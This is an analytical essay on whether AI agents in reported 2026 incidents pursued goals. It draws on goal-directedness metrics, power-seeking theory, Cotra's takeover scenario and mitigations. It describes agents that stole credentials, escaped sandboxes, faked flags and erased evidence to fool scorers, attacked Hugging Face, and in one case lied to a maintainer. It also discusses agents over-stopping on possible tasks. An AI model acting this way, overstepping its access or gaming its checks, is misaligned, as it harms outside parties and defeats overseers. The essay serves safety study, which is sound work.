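An iron filing would move right once and stay against the wall. A blind searcher tries random sequences of six moves, returning to A after each. Four of the 4,096 possible sequences reach G, so each try has a 1 in 1,024 chance. The searcher's chance of reaching G at least once is about 62% in 1,000 tries and about 99% in 5,000. A planner with a map works out a route through the gap and reaches G in six moves on its first try.

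If the wall fills the whole middle column, leaving no gap, the blind searcher will fail however often it tries, but the planner can determine that no route exists and report it.

If the agent gains a fifth action, which removes a wall square directly to its right, a planner can reach G in five steps: move right, remove the wall, and move right three times. The blind searcher could not have reached G before, even with a million extra attempts, but now it has a chance because one of the 3,125 possible five-step sequences works.

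This is why treating the limits of a problem as changeable matters more than the number of attempts. More attempts only explore the options an agent already considers. A real computer system has no action called "remove the wall", but an agent can type almost anything at a command line, and a capable model may realise that the wall is also software. OpenAI's agents acted on this when they tried to substitute easier versions of the programs they had to attack.

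An agent may also break through a wall when it could walk around it. With the gap open again, the permitted route takes six moves and the route through the wall takes five, so a planner that only minimizes the number of moves will break the wall.

Breaking through a barrier does not by itself prove that an agent planned to. But a blind search can't explain the Hugging Face attack, because there are far too many possible commands for random typing to have produced it. If the agents were only searching, their search was guided by models that could tell which options looked promising.

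### Putting a number on it

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a formula. They ask how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. They call the result maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG:

MEG = max over *m* of E [ Σ ( log *m*(action | situation) − log(1/*n*) ) ]

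Here *n* is the number of available actions, the sum runs over all the system's decisions, and E is the average over what the system does. Each *m* is a model of how something with the goal would behave. There is one model for each level of success, from lowest to highest, and each is as random as possible at that level, so that it includes no assumptions beyond the goal. The formula uses whichever model best predicts the system's decisions.

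In their example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right, with equal probability, and goes one way. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best model assigns that move a probability of 80%, so its average log prediction is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50 (using natural logarithms). Random guessing gives log(1/2), or −0.69, which is 0.19 lower.

| What the mouse does | How often it gets the cheese | MEG for the cheese |
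| --- | --- | --- |
| Picks a side at random | 50% | 0 |
| Always goes left | 50% | 0 |
| Goes towards the cheese 80% of the time | 80% | 0.19 |
| Always goes towards the cheese | 100% | 0.69 |
| Always goes away from the cheese | 0% | 0.69 |

The mouse that always goes left is perfectly predictable but, like the filings, scores 0, because the cheese doesn't help explain its movements. The mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as the one that always finds it, because missing it every time is not due to chance either.

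The measure has a weakness that appears when an agent has three possible actions. Suppose a server refuses an office agent's request for a report. The agent can say that it was refused, use a colleague's password or exploit a flaw in the server. Either of the last two would get it the report, but it always uses the password. If we assume that its goal is to get the report, the best model gives each of the two working routes a probability of 1/2, so the score is log(1/2) − log(1/3), or 0.41. If we assume instead that its goal is to use the password, the same behaviour scores log 3, or 1.10, which is the highest possible score.

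The score therefore depends on which goal we choose to measure. MacDermott and colleagues warn that any system that always does the same thing in the same situation looks perfectly goal-directed if its goal is defined as taking those same actions, so measuring a language model against the text it writes would reveal little. They also found that the score for a goal falls as the goal gets easier, because more kinds of behaviour would achieve it. An agent that gets into a system therefore gives weaker evidence of wanting to get in if there were twenty ways in than if there was only one.

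The method also requires researchers to run different behaviours in the same environment, so nobody can calculate a score for the July attack from its records alone.

### Do language models use all the ability they have?

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how willing a model is to use its abilities for a task. A model that fails may lack the skill or may not be using it. To separate these explanations, the researchers estimated each model's relevant skills, then set four main tasks that required combining them. If a model's skills should let it solve 80 of 100 tasks but it solves only 50, the shortfall suggests that it isn't fully using its abilities.

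Most models fell short in this way in April 2025. Companies have since replaced those models, and the finding may not hold for newer ones, such as the persistent model behind most of the July attack.

The paper also notes that many ethical principles depend on agents being only partially goal-directed, since the end doesn't justify every means. The office agent that reports a refusal instead of using the password leaves an ability unused, which is what its manager should want.

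*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that success at a task becomes weaker evidence of good intentions as systems grow more capable, because behaving well may also be useful to a system with the wrong goal. Researchers then need to examine the model's internals as well as its behaviour.

### Four tests

Even without a score for the incidents, we can ask four questions about the agents' behaviour. The answers for simpler cases show how much we can conclude from each question.

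| Question | Iron filings | Thermostat | Romeo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does it recover after a new block? | No | Only by heating more | Yes, by another route |
| Does it change when the goal moves? | Yes, they follow the magnet | Yes, if someone turns the dial | Yes, he follows Juliet |
| Does it end when the goal is met? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does it weigh costs? | No | No | Yes, though he accepts nearly any |

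Iron filings follow a moving magnet and stop when they reach it, so neither behavior alone is strong evidence that an agent has a goal. If an agent finds a new route and weighs the drawbacks of its options, that is harder to explain without a goal.

Individual agents recovered from new blocks many times. For example, one got around OpenAI's network controls on 9 July, and Claude Mythos 5 recovered when it needed a PyPI account.

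Before OpenAI rebuilt the package service, the agents left notes in files. Two days after the rebuild, they were writing notes in folder names. This is not strong evidence that they were pursuing a goal, because the later agents were new runs of a model that had done part of its training while agents could still leave notes in files. They may have been repeating something the model had learned in training.

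Recovery also had limits. When Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, some of those that noticed hardly reacted. In the reasoning that Wijk and colleagues published, one agent considered replacing an expired credential for another service but decided to wait. Another thought it had lost access because the server was overloaded, and also waited. A third told the board that its credential no longer worked. An agent firmly pursuing a goal would have looked for another way in. Other agents returned to the package service that day and obtained administrator credentials there, so the group recovered better than some of its members did.

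If the agents were pursuing a goal, their behavior should change when the goal changes. Nobody changed an agent's goal during the attack to test this, but in a rough comparison across assignments, what the agents sought depended on what they had been asked to do. An agent that needed a protein file looked for that file, one that needed hospital data took hospital data, and the ExploitGym agents looked for ways to get a flag accepted.

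Agents with the same instructions also behaved differently depending on whether they had already seen their derived flag. Those that had seen it tried to erase the evidence, while the others took care to avoid seeing it. DUPB, an agent that hadn't seen its flag, asked whether a new way of faking a command's output could stage a capture that looked legitimate. The agent that had shared the method said yes, but told DUPB to practise with a harmless marker, because a failed attempt might show it the flag. Both kinds of behaviour make sense if the agents were trying to get an accepted score.

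Many agents also drifted from their own tasks. On finding the board, one thought, "Maybe we should join reset orchestration lane". Agents often took up such work without much thought about whether it would help them. The investigators classified the reasons 100 agents had for joining the attack. Of these agents, 66 showed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials, 44 were exploring opportunistically, 25 joined partly because of another agent's assignment or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help their peers or the group.

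Part of this drift was reasonable, even though it looks as if the agents had strayed from the goal of their search. A general method of fooling the scorer would have helped every agent on the board, including the one working on it. The investigators found that agents preferred work that would also help with their own tasks and didn't seem to leave the shared work to others.

The agents had flags that OpenAI's test would have accepted, but they kept working because they believed a stricter scorer would reject them. A search that stopped once it could pass the environment's own test would have ended there. These agents were trying to pass a test that existed only in their reasoning. That is good evidence of a represented goal, even in the realist's sense, and of how badly such a goal can misdirect an agent.

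What an agent would do after succeeding is much less clear, because submitting an answer ended its run. The best clue comes from PHASEONE[big], the agent with the very large budget that coordinated much of the cheating. It hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs the agents had to attack. When the agents it sent to look found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face, which an intruder that wanted access for its own sake would have had no reason to do. But the record ends shortly afterwards, so the agent may have run out of budget.

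Agent 49903 first suggested that volunteers leave behind programs to report on the scorer. When its own turn came, it considered a more ambitious version that could have interfered with the scoring. It was more than 90% confident in the evidence for the derived flag, thought the new trick would help in less than 5% of cases, and estimated the risk of failure at perhaps more than 20%. So it dropped the idea and deleted its program minutes before submitting.

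The group also learned which experiments to avoid. One agent volunteered for a test that might crash its machine and never reported back. Within about ten minutes, other agents had posted warnings not to repeat it.

Some agents considered more than their own score. KAM1196A had promised to take down its own target program to see whether an easier one would replace it. If none did, it would almost certainly fail its task. It tried to delay by two hours. Another agent argued that KAM1196A had already spoiled its chances by seeing its flag, and that the result could save hundreds of others. KAM1196A wrote that its "gut says don't throw away" the remaining budget, then decided to honour the promise. The investigators could not confirm that it went through with it. Neither a thermostat nor an agent that cared only about its own score would behave this way, unless the agent had given up hope of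 scoring.

Harm to Hugging Face rarely entered these calculations. The agents weighed costs carefully, but mostly costs to their tasks and to each other.

### Were they playing a part?

One objection is that the agents were acting out a story. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argued in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023) that a chatbot is best understood as playing a character, because it learned to continue human writing. A hacking exercise with a hidden flag prompts the model to play a hacker. The message board added the roles of coordinator, recruiter and volunteer. The agents' language often fits this explanation. For example, one agent asked another whether it would accept "permadeath", a term from video games.

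Role-play may well explain the agents' tone, and perhaps why some sacrificed themselves when a coordinator called for it. But a character can have goals, and a model that plays the character well will choose actions that serve them. Those actions are still real, even if the model takes them while playing a role.

If the objection is right and the goal belongs to a role the model is playing, changing the role should end the goal. Some of Anthropic's replays fit this prediction. Opus 4.7 stopped engaging with the real company's website once the operator forbade it in a note. But a goal that comes from the task would also disappear when the task changes, so these results can't show whether the model was playing a role or doing the task it was given.

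### The "hot mess" argument

A more serious challenge comes from research suggesting that models fail in a muddle more often than by pursuing the wrong goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same questions many times and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is a consistent mistake, and variance is inconsistency from one attempt to the next. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared error of 9, all of it bias. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half also has an average squared error of 9, but its answers average 10, so all of its error is variance. The researchers call variance's share of the error "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. A model pursuing the wrong goal should be wrong in the same way each time.

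The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors were.

Hard questions take longer, so the researchers checked whether difficulty explained this by comparing long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were still clearly more incoherent, although about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones they were about as coherent as smaller models or less coherent. The researchers predict from these results that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

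The agents' behaviour in the July records was often messy. Agents set off their own tripwires and had to apologise to the board for the false alarms. One accidentally impersonated another and triggered an action on its behalf. Some wrongly predicted, from almost no data, when their machines would next reset. Several thought Hugging Face might be hosting their targets, and Wijk and colleagues could not work out why they thought so.

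Still, the argument is a poor fit for the attack as a whole, partly because what counts as incoherent depends on what we measure. An agent that escapes its sandbox by a different route each time takes different actions but gets the same result. The study measured answers and test passes, for which the right result was known, and did not look for hidden goals.

Groups of agents can also correct errors that a single agent would keep. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging the answers from several attempts reduces variance in proportion to the number of attempts, but they expected this to be impractical for agents acting in the world, because such agents often can't undo an action. Comparing observations on the message board gave the agents a rough substitute for averaging. When some agents blamed the resets on memory faults, others reported resets without any memory problem, and the theory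 lost support. Hundreds of individually erratic agents could therefore make steady progress on one target.

The most important exception, which the researchers themselves name, is training that rewards the wrong thing. They believe the tasks they used had properly specified goals, but they worry that with flawed rewards, bias will come to dominate as models improve. OpenAI found that it had made this kind of mistake by rewarding agents for getting past barriers. The models in the study also date from 2025 and are far less capable than those in the July attack, so the trend might not continue.

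### A goal for the task, or one that lasts?

A task-bound goal begins and ends with an assignment, while a model would keep a lasting goal across tasks, whatever it was asked to do.

There is strong evidence that the agents' goals were tied to their assigned tasks. Agents found new routes, pursued what their assignments called for, kept going until they believed they could pass, and weighed risks to do so. The companies describe their own cases similarly. OpenAI writes that agents attacked outside services "in pursuit of their goal of solving the evaluation tasks". OpenAI also writes in its summary that the same models acted against the goals of those tasks. These descriptions are compatible because an agent can aim for a passing score while defeating the purpose of the test.

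In July, Anthropic reported no sign of a model "pursuing a goal of its own" in its first three incidents, and said that Claude had worked only on the assigned challenge. Anthropic later changed its view of how much the models were to blame, but the recklessness it then described was in how they carried out a task.

The agents' readiness to help each other is the best candidate for a lasting tendency, because it appeared in several kinds of work and was not part of any task's instructions.

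But James's comparison suggests a way to tell a habit from a goal. Romeo pursues one end by many means. Agents that use message boards and borrowed credentials to find a protein file, a cancer statistic or a flag pursue many ends by similar means, which looks more like a habit that training has instilled. The volunteers who gave up their own runs are harder to explain this way because helping seems to have become an end in itself for them, although they were still helping to pass the test.

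The agents' concealment is also consistent with pursuing their task rather than plans beyond it. Wherever the investigators saw agents reason about faking their records, the aim was to fool the automatic scorer. Agents rarely seemed concerned about hiding from people, and the clearest cases of this involved misleading labels on malicious files and code at Hugging Face. A model with plans beyond its task would have had a strong reason to hide from the people who could retrain it or shut it down. This evidence is limited because the investigators relied on AI agents for most of the reading, and a well-hidden plan would be the hardest thing for those agents to find.

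An agent's behaviour during a task may not show which goal it is pursuing. MacDermott and colleagues prove that when every route to a target passes through an intermediate step, a system will look at least as goal-directed towards the step as towards the target. For example, if every way of passing a test requires internet access, an agent's actions can't show whether access is a goal in itself or only a means of passing the test.

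In a better experiment, researchers would let an agent finish its task, then leave it running with a large budget and a credential within reach that is irrelevant to the task. An agent whose only goal was to complete the task would have no reason to use the credential. If agents regularly used it anyway, after many tasks unrelated to one another, the assigned tasks could not explain why.

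## Does this bear out the prediction that capable systems will seek access and power?

Some researchers predicted something like the 2026 break-ins long before language models could use a computer. They argued that more money, computing power and access will usually help an agent, whatever it is trying to achieve, and that it can't achieve anything once someone has switched it off. A capable system should therefore seek access and resources, and avoid interruption, even if nobody gave it the goal of gaining power.

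### The chess robot

In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro predicted that almost all advanced systems would protect their goals from alteration, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, Omohundro imagined a robot that only plays chess. It can't win games while it is off, so it would try to stop anyone from unplugging it. It would also try to break into other machines, copy itself and steal resources. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that the robot would benefit from money for chess books and tutors. Scientific American describes a similar robot, told only to fetch coffee, that has a strong incentive to disable its off switch.

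In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) turned the idea into two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that an agent with almost any level of intelligence can have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some means make success more likely across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom's examples include staying in existence and keeping one's goals unchanged.

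Neither writer thought the tendency was unavoidable. Omohundro, as Bostrom quotes him, described "drives" as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom was also writing mainly about hypothetical agents far more intelligent than any human.

### What the theorem proves

Turner, Smith and colleagues proved a mathematical version of this prediction in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, published in final form in 2021).

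Suppose a machine can end up in one of three states for good: off, sorting files or playing music. It first chooses whether to switch off or stay on, and if it stays on, it can settle in either of the other two states. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to these states, and "off" gets the highest reward in two of them. Staying on is therefore best in two thirds of the cases.

If staying on leaves *n* end states open, it is best in *n*/(*n* + 1) of the cases, or three quarters with three end states and 99% with 99.

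Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it, roughly, by the average reward an agent could get from a position across many possible goals. If each state's reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, being switched off is worth 1/2 on average. A choice between two end states is worth 2/3 on average, because the agent can pick the one with the larger reward.

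The general theorem covers any environment in which the options after one action include a copy of the options after another. For any set of rewards, at least half of the ways to arrange them among the states, leaving ties aside, favour the action that keeps more options open. In *Pac-Man*, for example, most possible rewards make it best to avoid dying, although most of them are unrelated to the game's score.

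The proof assumes a world with a finite number of states, all of them visible to the agent, and an agent that always acts optimally. It also gives every rearrangement of the rewards the same weight, whereas developers try to choose good rewards. Turner and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and they only conjecture that such agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others.

Turner and Tadepalli relaxed the assumption of optimal behaviour in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They found that imperfect agents also show the tendency, provided that their decision-making can be redirected towards different targets. An appendix raises "at least half" to "at least three quarters" for the main example in the earlier work.

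### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow objects that something can be useful to have without being worth the trouble of getting. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their aims, but few try to become one, because they value the time it would take more than the money. Likewise, an agent that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to acquire advanced technology first.

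Gallow supposes that an agent's desires are random and asks which choices become more likely. He finds only three biases: towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. The last sounds like power-seeking, but it can favour risking death over staying safe. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. More of its possible plans begin with roulette, so random desires tend to favour it.

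Gallow also shows that an agent with random desires is as likely to prefer any one complete plan as any other. But agents with different plans can still take the same first step. If an agent has ten equally likely plans and nine of them begin with getting a key, there is a 90% chance that it will start by getting the key.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that are often conflated. The weakest is that power would help agents with many different goals. A stronger claim is that many agents will pursue power. The strongest is that they will pursue it so far that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control of its future. Thorstad uses himself as an example. He has many uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Getting from the weakest claim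 to the strongest requires showing that AI agents lack such competing concerns.

He also criticises the theorem's method of counting end states. Suppose the machine in the example could retire to any of ten harmless screensavers instead of switching off. There would then be twelve end states, and a screensaver would be best in ten cases out of twelve. By the same reasoning as before, most agents would retire. If that is true, developers have an easy fix. If a clever agent would instead see that the ten screensavers are much the same as being off, then the number of end states is a poor guide to its behaviour.

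Thorstad's remaining objection is that real agents don't get their goals at random. Even if most rearrangements of a person's values would make robbing an old lady attractive, that doesn't mean the person came close to having such values. The theorem does not model how training shapes an agent's values, which is what matters.

That objection seems right, but training can make an agent either less or more inclined to seek access than one with random goals. OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded its agents for getting past barriers, so we don't need to assume random goals to explain why those agents sought access.

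The July attack also weakens one of Thorstad's reasons for optimism. He asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure, and it refused, giving the correct moral reasons. A month after his June 2026 paper, OpenAI's agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was unauthorised and then carried on. That a model can explain why something is wrong is therefore weak evidence about what it will do when it is stuck on a task.

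### Where more power is clearly better

Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) replies to Gallow and to Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). Tarsney thinks the thesis contains some truth. He ranks one position as more powerful than another if an agent could bring about everything from the first that it could from the second, and more. On this definition, an agent that is good at pursuing its goals never prefers the less powerful position.

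But many positions can't be ranked this way. An agent that finds almost any outcome acceptable mainly wants protection against the few bad ones, while an agent that finds few outcomes acceptable wants the power to secure those. Nobody can say which sort of power an agent will choose without knowing which kind of agent it is. Tarsney therefore expects the thesis to predict little in a world of many competing powers. It predicts more if an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would serve almost any goal.

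Computer accounts are an unusually clear case. An administrator can normally do everything an ordinary user can and more, so administrator rights rank higher whatever the task. This may be why agents with very different assignments kept trying to become administrators. But the ranking holds only if the agent doesn't care how it got the rights. If it objects to breaking rules, getting a flag honestly and getting it with stolen rights are different outcomes, and stolen rights can't provide the first.

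Tarsney adds that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If everyone in a group of friends will agree to any pizza topping that another suggests, each of them has complete power over the order. Conflict arises when they want different things and won't give way. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that states seek power without destroying all their rivals, partly because those states may care a little about people elsewhere.

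### How a firewall becomes part of the problem

In his talk, Omohundro said that a system with a reason to modify itself would "treat any barriers as problems to solve". Responsible Intelligent Systems' blog post *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018) treats such fears as fantasies. That is fair for an ordinary chess program, which considers only legal moves. Its calculations don't include its power cable, so it won't defend the cable however well it plays.

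A language-model agent can consider anything it can describe, and it learned from text that describes firewalls and passwords as well as chess. Suppose the office agent's only aim is a sales summary that the manager accepts. Its picture of the situation might include these facts:

| Fact | Current state | What would change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The network | Closed | A route through another service |
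| The agent's permission to read the report | Refused | An administrator's login |
| The manager's check | Requires plausible totals | Invented totals that look right |

To the manager, the closed network protects the company, the refusal is somebody's decision, and the check exists to catch bad work. But if the agent is only looking for changes that end in an accepted summary, all three are things it could change. So is the grader, which is why breaking out of a sandbox and cheating on a test so often go together.

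The agent will leave something alone only if doing so is part of its goal. One way to arrange this is to penalize interference. Suppose the agent scores each route by its chance of success, subtracts 0.6 if the route breaks a rule, and picks the route with the highest score. The permitted route works 40% of the time and the forbidden one 90%. The forbidden route scores 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, which is less than 0.4, so the agent stays within the rules. But if the task is impossible by permitted means, the permitted route scores 0 and the agent breaks the rule. A penalty that is large enough for ordinary tasks can therefore be too small for tasks where the agent gets stuck.

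A limit that no chance of success can outweigh would hold in both cases, and is closer to how Thorstad feels about robbing banks. But it also has to cover the right actions. Omohundro imagined giving a system a revulsion to changing its own code, and expected it to build another system to do the work instead.

Knowing a rule is also not enough to make an agent follow it. Many of OpenAI's agents treated the rule limiting them to one named vulnerability as just another fact to plan around. They expected the scorer to check it, so they tried to deceive the scorer.

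### Testing the prediction on the record

The best evidence for the prediction is that agents tried similar means in very different tasks. Agents looking for a protein file, county earnings or a flag in a capture-the-flag exercise all used credentials that weren't theirs. Claude Mythos 5 sought an email account, a phone number and money to publish one software package.

Some agents also kept access they had no definite use for, such as access to the Modal customer's sandbox after they found no solutions there. We would expect this if agents valued access as generally useful.

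But a trained habit could produce much of the same behaviour without the agent working out whether access helps in a given case. Mythos 5 fits the theory well, since it stopped looking for money once it found a free email provider. Habit better explains the agents that joined the work on the board without much thought.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, judged that the agents in the OpenAI, Anthropic and UK cases were focused on completing their tasks, or appearing to, and not on any broader goal. That does not refute Omohundro or Bostrom, whose arguments also apply to agents with no broader goal, such as the chess robot. But it counts against the stronger claim that agents would keep accumulating power beyond what their tasks required, because an agent that seeks access only to complete a task has no use for it afterwards.

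A few agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face, and Google's Gemini stopped all three of its intrusions after identifying the companies as real. These cases show that agents do not always use a means that would help them reach their goal, though they were the exception among agents that had spent hours on the message board.

Self-preservation, the most famous part of the prediction, is hard to find in the published accounts. Some agents gave up their own runs so that others could learn how the scorer worked. Bostrom had allowed for something like this, since software agents can easily make exact copies of themselves and the survival of one copy may matter little to them as long as the goal survives. He suggested that a population of advanced agents might resemble a "functional soup" more than a society of separate individuals. The July agents were much simpler than the ones he had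 in mind, but several hundred runs of the same model working on one shared project roughly fit that description.

New models have not always behaved worse than their predecessors in controlled tests, even though Bostrom also expected more intelligent agents to be better at recognising useful means. GPT-6 Astra left the planted flags alone and Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its simulated sandbox, although both are more capable than models that misbehaved in these tests. If these results carry over to real work, they fit Omohundro's qualification that the drives can be counteracted.

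The record therefore supports a modest version of the prediction, which is that across many different tasks, agents will often seek access that helps them complete the task unless their training or instructions prevent it. The record gives little support to the claim that agents want power for anything beyond the task.

### How serious was it?

OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot", but its technical report describes the attack as an outlier that required unusual conditions at once: impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. These conditions are related, because an impossible task keeps a persistent agent running long enough to find a message board.

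The Institute for Security and Technology rated the incidents at Level 2 on its own scale, which runs from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (a fundamental compromise of the means of control). Incidents reach Level 2 when they spread from a test environment to production systems and several of them show the same warning sign. Here the shared sign was agents acquiring resources without authorisation. The UK case, in which an agent also deceived people, worried the Institute most. It published the rating on 6 August, almost three weeks before the two long reports revealed how many agents had worked together, so it doesn't reflect everything now known.

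Others place more responsibility on the people who ran the tests. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," said Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*. Stephen Casper of Harvard thought the test was neither well isolated nor well monitored. Joshua Saxe, who previously worked on AI security at Meta, said that the testing itself was "totally normal" but that OpenAI should probably have completely cut its environment off from the rest of the world.

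Hobbhahn of Apollo Research disagreed with Woodward in the same article. He accepts that the model probably had no malicious goals, but says that hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to solve the task. The instructions published later limited agents to one vulnerability, which supports his view. Despite the ordinary mistakes involved, Saxe expects people to look back on the incident as a turning point, because models have become capable enough for a failed test to damage real systems.

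Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, gave the most alarming estimate, writing in a personal capacity. The cheating publicly known six months earlier involved single agents editing tests or opening answer files. She felt that the attack was more than halfway from that cheating to a full AI takeover.

Her reason was that the number of agents, their cooperation, the ambition of their plans and their willingness to falsify records had all gone far beyond earlier cases at once. She argued that another jump of that size could lead agents to try hard to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. She thought leading models would probably be capable of this within six months, or by about the end of February 2027.

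In Cotra's takeover scenario, the hidden agents would then compromise the systems meant to detect them and recruit newer, more capable models. Meanwhile, the company would hand over more of its work to AI, until the agents effectively controlled the company. If governments and armed forces also depended on the company's models by then, the agents might be able to seize power by force.

"More than halfway" is a judgement, and there is no agreed scale for checking it. The remaining steps could also be much harder than the ones agents have already taken. Getting into a badly guarded server is weak evidence that agents could deceive a whole company for months while people were looking for them.

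Still, Cotra's scenario weakens the case for better isolation. A hacking test can run without the internet, so it is easy to isolate. But an agent that writes a company's code or helps run its computers needs access to them, so the company can't isolate it in the same way. How worrying the incidents are depends largely on whether monitoring and training can provide the protection that isolation provides in a test.

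### What a catastrophe would still require

Thorstad sets out an argument by Joseph Carlsmith that power-seeking AI could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. In his argument, powerful agents become feasible and people have strong incentives to build them, but aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive. Some of the misaligned agents seek power over people, this grows until humanity is entirely disempowered, and the result is a catastrophe. The 2026 incidents are evidence that developers build and run misaligned agents, and that such agents take access they shouldn't have. They are much weaker evidence for the later steps of the argument.

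A takeover would need at least three things beyond these cases:

| What it would require | What has happened | What has not been shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An aim that outlasts the task | Agents passed projects on to one another | A model pursuing the same aim whatever its assignment |
| Survival after discovery | Agents regained internet access after a repair | A model that keeps running after its developer tries to shut it down |
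| Harm at scale | Agents got code onto strangers' machines | Widespread or lasting damage |

The agents' goals seem to have been tied to their assignments, but a project can outlast an agent even if no agent has a lasting goal. Cotra points out that some of the work on the board continued through several agents' lifetimes because new agents read the notes and took over. A developer that looked only for lasting goals inside the model could miss an aim that is passed on through a shared file.

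Philosophers also disagree about whether a capable agent would try to keep its goals. Bostrom thought it would have reason to, because it is more likely to achieve a goal if it still has that goal in the future. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that an agent can be rational about means without trying to keep its goals.

Agents have survived discovery only in a limited sense. They got back onto the internet soon after OpenAI's repair, and some later used key material that earlier agents had left behind. But they all still ran on OpenAI's computers, so the company could end their runs once it understood what was happening. To survive that, a model would need a copy of itself on machines its developer couldn't reach, or would have to avoid discovery, as in Cotra's scenario.

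An agent could do great damage during a single task even without a lasting aim, as in the example of the cancer cure. So far the damage has been limited, but some agents have used methods that could spread it widely. Mythos 5's malicious package ran on 15 real systems. An agent also left altered software in OpenAI's package service, although OpenAI found no sign that any machine had fetched it.

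## What makes an agent stop instead?

Developers and testers can try to make a blocked agent stop by changing its instructions, giving it a way to abandon the task, correcting flawed tasks or training it differently. They can also strengthen the barriers around it and monitor it more closely in case those measures fail.

### Clearer instructions

The easiest thing to change is the system prompt, the instructions a developer puts before every task. OpenAI's programming agent Codex has a system prompt that encourages the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran without the system prompts OpenAI uses in its products.

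After the attack, OpenAI built a test based on ExploitGym that measures how readily a model attacks systems outside its task. With a production system prompt and harness, this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold.

This was a preliminary result on one evaluation, and OpenAI's two published accounts don't quite agree on what the company tested. The summary names the ChatGPT prompt and harness, while the technical report names ChatGPT in one passage and Codex in another. OpenAI may have tested both, or one of the names may be a mistake. OpenAI also changed the prompt and the harness together, so the result doesn't show how much of the effect came from the wording alone.

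If the reduction had applied in July, about seven agents would have joined the attack on Hugging Face instead of about 700. But a single agent was enough to find the exposed credentials and post them for everyone.

The UK institute's prompt set no limit on using the internet against real targets. Nobody knows whether adding a sentence to set such a limit would have stopped the agent that lied to a software maintainer. The institute could find out by repeating the test on a simulated copy of the internet, with and without that sentence.

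Other evidence on whether instructions stop agents is mixed. Claude Opus 4.7 always obeyed the operator's note in Anthropic's replays, but many ExploitGym agents broke the rule limiting them to one vulnerability. One difference is that the note forbade exactly what Opus 4.7 was about to do. Testers can't foresee every route an agent will find, so it is safer to list what the agent may contact and forbid everything else.

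Testers sometimes leave protections out to measure the most a model can do. That is a good reason to switch off a filter that blocks hacking, since the filter would hide the model's skill, but a weaker reason to omit a rule limiting which systems the agent may attack, because an agent can use all its skill on the assigned system without touching others.

### A way to stop

An agent also needs a working way to stop. The stop command failed in the early Claude Opus 4.6 run, which suggests that testers should check stop commands as carefully as the sandbox. The agent must also be able to give an honest answer when it stops, an option that agents in JPMorgan Chase's experiments sometimes lacked.

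A cleaner experiment would give two groups of agents the same mix of possible and impossible tasks, but give only one group a working command for declaring a task impossible. Researchers could then measure whether the command prevents break-ins on the impossible tasks and how often agents use it too soon on the possible ones.

OpenAI is expanding its use of training graders that assess how an agent did a task as well as whether it finished. These graders reward agents for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely when necessary. This should give agents a reason to stop honestly, which they lack when graders reward only success.

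OpenAI described these graders in August but gave no results for them. GPT-6 Astra later tried to get around access errors much less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. The graders may have contributed, since OpenAI had said it was already building many of its alignment advances into its next generation of models, but the two models differ in many other ways.

Rewarding agents for stopping can also make them give up on tasks they could have finished. Suppose an agent correctly judges whether a task is possible in 90% of cases, and 50 of its 1,000 tasks are impossible. It correctly stops on 45 of these, but also stops on 95 of the 950 possible tasks, so about two thirds of its stops are mistakes.

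If 300 of the tasks are impossible, close to the lower estimate for ExploitGym, the agent stops correctly on 270 and wrongly on 70, so only about a fifth of its stops are mistakes. Declaring a task impossible therefore makes more sense in an experimental hacking test than in routine office work, where most tasks can be done.

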